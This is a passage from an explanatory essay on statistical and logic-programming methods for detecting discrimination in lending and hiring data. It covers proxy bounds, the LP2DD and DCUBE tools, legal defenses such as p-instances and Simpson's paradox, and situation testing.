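Inferring how a group was treated from data that doesn't record membership in it resembles a privacy attack, in which someone combines an anonymized dataset with outside knowledge to learn about the people in it. Ruggieri and colleagues pointed out the parallel in 2010 but left open whether methods from privacy research would help. *Anti-discrimination Analysis Using Privacy Attack Strategies* (Ruggieri, 2014) took up the question by treating an anti-discrimination authority as the attacker. One of the strategies uses Fréchet bounds, which limit how much two groups can overlap when only their sizes are known. If 80% of a neighborhood's residents are Black and 95% have bad credit, then between 75% and 80% are both. Step 1 of the proof above uses the lower bound.

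Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, apply the same bounds to every neighborhood at once. This gives the full range of disparities between two groups that are consistent with the data, and no method can narrow it without further assumptions. They prove that the range shrinks to a single number only if the neutral attributes perfectly predict either the group or the outcome. Assuming that race makes no difference to outcomes within a neighborhood would also give a single number. In the redlining example, the Black residents' rate would then be exactly 95%, but an analyst looking for discrimination can hardly make that assumption.

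Kallus and colleagues tested their bounds on 14,903 US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which the applicants' race was known. When they used county and income in place of race, the ranges all contained the true disparity but were too wide to rule out zero. Better proxies helped in a second study, of doses of the blood thinner warfarin, where genetic data were informative enough to show that a dosing algorithm missed Asian patients' need for a high dose more often than other patients'.

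The problem matters in practice in the United States, where lenders are not allowed to collect applicants' race for car loans, credit cards and other non-mortgage products. Regulators have instead estimated race from surnames and addresses. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) used such estimates in a car-loan case against Ally Bank that settled for $98 million. These estimates can overstate or understate disparities. Kallus and colleagues cite two studies of mortgage data in which they exaggerated the true disparity. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) finds that using estimated race as a category in a regression pulls disparities toward the majority group, even when most of the estimates are correct, and can also create false signs of unfairness. A lower bound of the Pisa kind avoids both errors if its background figures are right, but it often proves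 nothing.

Federal regulators are now less likely to run such analyses. Place (2026) reports in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* that the federal government has largely stopped enforcing discrimination law in lending and housing, and that California legislators have passed a bill to let the state do more. In October 2026, two nonprofit groups sued the CFPB for removing or narrowing three protections in its fair-lending rules, according to Rouzer (2026) in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

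### Finding the proxies automatically

In the Pisa method, the analyst supplies the background rules. *Proxy Attribute Discovery in Machine Learning Datasets via Inductive Logic Programming* (Gonçalves, Gouveia and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that finds such rules without prior knowledge of the subject. It uses inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that produces logical rules from examples. The tool translates a sample of a dataset's rows into logical facts and searches for rules that predict a protected attribute from the others, such as "if the marital status is husband, the sex is male". It then checks each rule against the whole dataset. The tool needs a dataset that records the protected attribute, so it can't replace the census in the redlining example, but an analyst could learn rules from one dataset and apply them to another.

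The tool scores each rule by precision, recall and coverage. Precision (β₂) is the share of people matching the rule's premise who belong to the predicted group, and recall (β₁) is the share of that group who match the premise. Coverage is the share of all records that the rule predicts correctly. By default the tool requires a precision above 85%, a recall above 15% and a coverage above 10%. By Theorem 6.2, a rule that only just meets these thresholds supports only weak conclusions about discrimination. Even if a bank refused everyone who matched the premise, the analyst could be sure only that it refused at least 15% of the protected group.

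Gonçalves and colleagues ran the tool on ten datasets. It found 15 proxy relations with the default thresholds and 83, spread over eight of the datasets, with the most permissive ones. Ten of the 15 come from the German credit data, with an average precision of 98%. For the German rule with the highest recall, the recall and coverage together imply that the predicted group makes up 96.3% of the file, the same share as the borrowers marked "foreign worker = yes". Predicting this value for everyone would be right 96.3% of the time, so 98% is hardly an improvement. The tool has no counterpart to extended lift, which would have shown how small the improvement is.

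A rule from the Ricci dataset, on promotions in a fire department, is more convincing. It predicts that candidates with a combined exam score above 79 are white, and it is right 94% of the time, although white candidates make up less than 60% of the dataset. The department based its promotions on this score, so it would probably cite the same attribute in its defense that serves here as a proxy for race.

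## From a statistical rule to a legal argument: LP2DD and DCUBE

A rule with a high extended lift can start a legal case but not decide it, because the employer or bank may have had a lawful reason for its decisions. The Pisa group wrote a program called LP2DD ("logic programming to discover discrimination") to represent the arguments on both sides. Two papers describe it, both titled *Integrating induction and deduction for finding evidence of discrimination*. In the first, by Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2009), an auditor runs an automated decision system on a pool of cases and searches its decisions for rules. The longer journal version, by Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini (2010), covers historical decision records in general, as well as statistical significance, affirmative action and favoritism.

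Data mining uses induction, going from individual cases to general rules by counting records. LP2DD then uses deduction, running a logic program written in Prolog to work out what follows from facts and definitions. The mined rules serve as the facts. An analyst could, for example, define evidence as any rule that names a protected group, ends in a refusal and has an extended lift of at least α, and the program would return every rule that fits. Because the definitions are separate from the mining, the analyst can change a legal definition without mining the records again.

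### The complaint and the defense

A complainant must present prima facie evidence, which is enough to prove a point unless the other side rebuts it. The Pisa group restates its model of the dispute in its 2013 chapter in *Discrimination and Privacy in the Information Society*, edited by Custers, Calders and colleagues. In principle, a complainant needs to show only that one person was treated worse than another, but this can be hard to prove, so she may point to a pattern instead. She needs a rule A,B → refused whose extended lift reaches the threshold α, and she must belong to group A and fit context B. If no such rule exists, the records favor the respondent, the employer or bank she accuses.

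How well a pattern alone can support a complaint depends on the jurisdiction. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact in AI Accountability Sources* lists two further changes in US federal policy, an executive order of April 2025 and a Justice Department rule of December 2025. The rule rescinded parts of the department's regulations under Title VI, the law against discrimination in federally funded programs.

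Once the complainant has shown a pattern, the respondent must justify the practice behind it. The respondent looks for a neutral condition D that most of group A meets and that leads to refusal about as often as membership of A does. The PD rule A,B → C is a p-instance of the neutral rule D,B → C if

- conf(A,B → D) ≥ p, so at least a share p of the group meets the condition, and
- conf(D,B → C) ≥ p · conf(A,B → C), so the refusal rate under the neutral rule is at least p times the group's rate.

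MPI-SWS lecture slides, which credit the 2009 paper, give the example of a New York employer that refused 58% of the women who applied for a job. The employer says the job involves driving a truck. It refused 81% of the applicants who couldn't drive one, a group that included 91% of the women. The second condition holds for any p up to 1 because 0.81 is larger than 0.58, so the first condition sets the limit, and the rule about women is a p-instance for every p up to 0.91. The defense therefore succeeds if the court requires p = 0.9 and fails if it requires 0.95, and the definition gives no reason to prefer either value.

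The slides add that if p is close to 1, "there is no discrimination!" That doesn't follow, even if truck driving is essential to the job. Suppose 100 women applied, 91 of whom couldn't drive a truck, and the employer refused 58. Those 58 could include all nine women who could drive one, without changing any number in the example. A qualified woman would then have a strong complaint that the truck-driving rule wouldn't rebut.

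The test can also miss an employer who applies the requirement only to women. Imagine 100 women and 100 men, where 90 of the women and 10 of the men can't drive a truck. The employer refuses the 90 women who can't drive and hires everyone else, including the 10 men who can't. The refusal rate is 90% among women and also 90% among people who can't drive, because 90 of those 100 people are women. The rule about women is therefore a p-instance with p = 0.9.

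A complainant could expose this by adding D to the context and comparing women with men among the applicants who can't drive. She should use the risk difference, which would be 100 percentage points, rather than extended lift, which would be only 1.11 because 90% of the people in that context are women.

### When a neutral ground is a lawful one

In the German credit data, the vast majority of discriminatory rules were p-instances of some neutral rule. The Pisa group concludes in the chapter that prima facie evidence of discrimination is, "fortunately", extremely difficult to establish. The result supports a weaker conclusion, that a respondent who can search the data for a defense will usually find one.

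Small groups make this especially easy. One of the most striking German rules concerned three borrowers older than 52.6 who wanted a used car. Any attribute that all three share meets the first condition with p = 1. If a combination of such attributes picks out only those three, it also meets the second condition, because all three had bad credit. The respondent's neutral rule may then be as much a product of chance as the complainant's.

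The law might not accept all of these neutral grounds, because any attribute that is not on the analyst's list counts as neutral here. Some neutral attributes in the German file, such as credit history and savings, clearly relate to a borrower's ability to repay. A bank would find it harder to defend others, such as having a telephone, the number of dependents and the time spent at the current address. The number of dependents may also be related to sex or age. The chapter doesn't report how many discriminatory rules would remain if the respondent could use only grounds clearly related to repayment. And since the file records repayment rather than the bank's decisions, even a good ground would not show why the bank decided as it did.

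A postcode can pass the same test as a driving requirement. Another redlining example in the chapter uses invented numbers but is inspired by a real case against a Liverpool furniture store. The store rejects 99% of job applicants from one postal area, compared with 9% in the city as a whole, and 80% of the area's residents are Black. By the same reasoning as in the New York example, the store rejects at least 98.75% of the area's Black applicants, about 11 times the city's rate, and the chapter presents this as discrimination.

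The store could offer the postcode as its neutral ground. The protected group is Black people living in the area, so all of them meet the condition. The rejection rate for the whole area, 99%, is at least 0.99 times the rate for its Black residents, because that rate cannot exceed 100%. The rule about Black residents is therefore a p-instance of the postcode rule with p of at least 0.99, which is higher than for the truck-driving defense. Only a legal judgment about D can separate the two cases. A court can accept that a truck driver must be able to drive a truck and reject the idea that a furniture salesperson must live in a different part of Liverpool.

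Even a driving requirement needs this scrutiny. *IV. Bona Fide Occupational Requirement (BFOR)*, an archived Canadian government page, gives truck driving as an example of a requirement an employer can justify, and puts the burden of proof on the employer once the complainant has shown a prima facie case. But the Ontario Human Rights Commission's *Where driving is not an essential duty of a job* tells employers not to ask for a driver's license unless the essential duties of the job require one. According to the Law Society of Scotland's *Driving away candidates*, most employers whose cases reached the British equality commission conceded on reflection that they needed someone mobile or willing to travel, not someone with a license. An employer might show that license holders get hired more often and that fewer women hold licenses, and still lose because an employee could travel by bus instead.

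The Pisa group calls the truck requirement a "genuine occupational requirement", which is misleading because in European and British law the term usually covers jobs for which an employer may demand a protected characteristic itself. The Law Society of Scotland discusses it in connection with an advertisement for a male photographer, aged 25 to mid-30s, for a dramatic performance. To defend a neutral requirement such as truck driving, an employer must instead show that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The chapter quotes this test correctly, but the p-instance formula covers none of it. The formula measures how well D accounts for the refusals, but it can't show that the employer needed D or that no less harmful requirement would have worked.

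### Simpson's paradox as a defense

A respondent can also argue that the complainant has combined decisions that different people made separately. The best-known case concerns graduate admissions at Berkeley, which Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell analyzed in 1975. The university as a whole admitted a smaller share of women than of men, but the gap largely disappeared when they compared men and women who had applied to the same departments. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data vanishes or reverses within the parts. Invented figures for two departments show how it happens:

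| | Men applying | Men refused | Women applying | Women refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department 1 | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| Department 2 | 20 | 16 (80%) | 80 | 64 (80%) |
| Both | 100 | 48 (48%) | 100 | 72 (72%) |

Each department refuses men and women at the same rate. Women do worse overall because most of them apply to the department that refuses most people. The extended lift for women is 1.2 across the university and exactly 1 in each department.

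This defense is more demanding than the p-instance test because it compares men and women who meet the same neutral condition. The employer who excused men from the truck requirement could not have used it. Citing the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality, the Pisa group argues that if each department made its own decisions, the department-level rules are the right ones to examine. That answers a complaint against the admissions committees, but a complaint about the university's policy could still be valid if, for instance, the university gave fewer places to the departments that women tend to choose, or steered women toward those departments.

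The search through contexts treats "department 2" as just another context and reports rules for both the university and each department, so someone who knows how the university makes its decisions has to say which level matters.

### Affirmative action and favoritism

The analyst can also use the same search to find groups that did unusually well. To find possible affirmative action, the analyst keeps the list of disadvantaged groups but looks for rules of the form A,B → benefit granted. To find favoritism, the analyst instead lists a dominant group such as men and looks for contexts in which it received the benefit more often than average.

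The Pisa group argues for monitoring affirmative action as well as discrimination because, under the United Nations convention on racial discrimination, affirmative action must not leave separate rights in place once it has achieved its aims. The group's example from the German data is a rule that unemployed people over 52 had good credit 1.39 times as often as unemployed people in general. The group suggests that this could reflect support for older unemployed people who were starting businesses, but the rule shows only that the older borrowers repaid more often.

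Extended lift has a low maximum when an outcome is common. An analyst who tests for favoritism with the threshold that worked for refusals may therefore find none, even in a bank that never refuses its preferred customers.

### DCUBE

Using LP2DD required some familiarity with logic programming. *DCUBE* (Pedreschi, Turini and Ruggieri, 2010) moved the analysis into an Oracle database, so that people could query the rules in SQL, the standard language for databases. The name stands for "discrimination discovery in databases". A separate step extracts the classification rules, and the database stores them. DCUBE supplies functions, procedures and ready-made SQL code for legal analyses of direct and indirect discrimination, affirmative action and favoritism.

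The two-by-two table behind each rule is a value of a user-defined data type, which a programmer adds to the database along with the operations it supports. Extended lift, risk difference and the other measures of discrimination are operations on this table. A user who needs a measure that some court prefers can add it as another operation and immediately rank the stored rules by it.

The Pisa group hoped DCUBE would be used by organizations that own sensitive decision data, government anti-discrimination analysts, technical consultants in legal cases, and researchers in law, economics and the social sciences. One of its sample questions is under what conditions Black applicants had an extended lift above 1.8 in a company's recruitment data. Another is when white men get the best mortgage rates compared with the average. To answer the second question, the analyst must first divide the interest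 rates into bands, because the rules can handle only categories. The choice of bands may affect the answer.

At the 2010 SIGMOD database conference, the group explained the legal issues to visitors and let them write their own queries. The demonstration received an honorable mention in the conference's competition, according to KDD Lab's *Sigmod'10 Best Demo Award Competition*.

DCUBE and LP2DD are both discontinued, according to *Decision trees*, a University of Pisa page that lists Ruggieri's software. The page directs users to DD, a Python library on GitHub. It still offers the 2009 version of LP2DD for Windows, but its link to DCUBE's website leads to a web archive. It mentions no court or public authority that used either tool, and the documented uses of DCUBE are academic.

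In *Exploring Discrimination* (2012), Berendt and Preibusch tested a visual version, DCUBE-GUI, with non-experts recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They argued that software that simply blocks discriminatory patterns should be supplemented with tools for exploring them. *Better Decision Support through Exploratory Discrimination-Aware Data Mining* (2014) compared the two approaches and found that both led to significantly more correct decisions. Blocking worked better for people making decisions themselves, and exploration for people monitoring decisions for discrimination. The monitoring result gives some support to DCUBE's design, since DCUBE was meant for monitoring, but it doesn't show how well lawyers or regulators would manage with SQL.

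### Comparing people who are alike

In 2011 Ruggieri, Turini and their colleague B. T. Luong published a different method to address a basic weakness of the rules. A rule about women who apply for a job compares them with everyone else in the context, but the women and the men may differ in skills or other characteristics that an employer may lawfully consider. According to the MPI-SWS slides, a respondent can challenge these group averages in court because they mix people whose qualifications may be very different. Adding attributes to the context makes the people in it more alike but also makes the group smaller, and the smallest groups gave the least reliable results in the German data.

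The 2011 method imitates situation testing, in which investigators send out pairs of testers who match in everything relevant except, for example, race or sex, and see whether they are treated the same. For each woman whom a bank refused, the program finds the *k* most similar women and the *k* most similar men in the records, judging similarity only by attributes that the bank may lawfully consider. It then subtracts the men's refusal rate from the women's. If the bank refused three of the four most similar women and one of the four most similar men, the difference is 0.5. When the difference reaches a chosen threshold, the program labels the woman a possible victim, and a second step looks for simple rules that describe the women it labeled. This method assesses each woman's case individually, but four people of each sex is a very small sample. If the bank had refused four of those eight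 people at random, there would have been about a 24% chance that at least three of the four were women.

The method also has the problem of the neutral ground, because someone must decide which attributes make two people similar. José Álvarez and Ruggieri address this in their recent work on the comparator, the person with whom a court compares the complainant. Suppose a woman who earns €30,000 applies for a loan. Situation testing compares her with men who also earn €30,000. But if employers pay women less for the same work, a man with her education and job might earn €35,000, and he may be the fairer comparator. Álvarez and Ruggieri call the first comparison *ceteris paribus* (other things being equal) and the second *mutatis mutandis* (with the necessary changes made), and argue for the second.

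Their method, counterfactual situation testing, uses a causal model to estimate what the woman's other attributes would have been if she were a man. The program then looks for men who resemble this estimated profile, while still comparing her with women who resemble her as she is. It finds more possible cases of discrimination than the 2011 method, but it is less clear whether they would count as discrimination in law. A bank can reply that it has to lend on the income an applicant actually has, and that it isn't responsible for what employers pay. The parties could also dispute the causal model, which no dataset can fully confirm. As with the truck and the postcode, the choice of comparator raises the legal question of which differences between people a decision-maker may take as given.

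In 2016, Ruggieri and Turini wrote in *A KDD Process for Discrimination Discovery* that practitioners and legal scholars would accept these methods only if researchers provided case studies on real data, refined the methods to comply with legal rules and ethical principles, and settled on a standard process. In the process they proposed, the analyst first prepares the data and separates protected attributes from possible lawful reasons for a decision. The analyst then runs situation testing for several values of *k* and builds a readable model of who suffered discrimination. Finally, the analyst checks the most important rules with logistic regression, which estimates how group membership relates to a decision when other factors stay fixed. Ruggieri and Turini chose this method partly because lawyers and economists already knew it. They based the process on a study of possible gender discrimination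 in research funding, which used records of real decisions.
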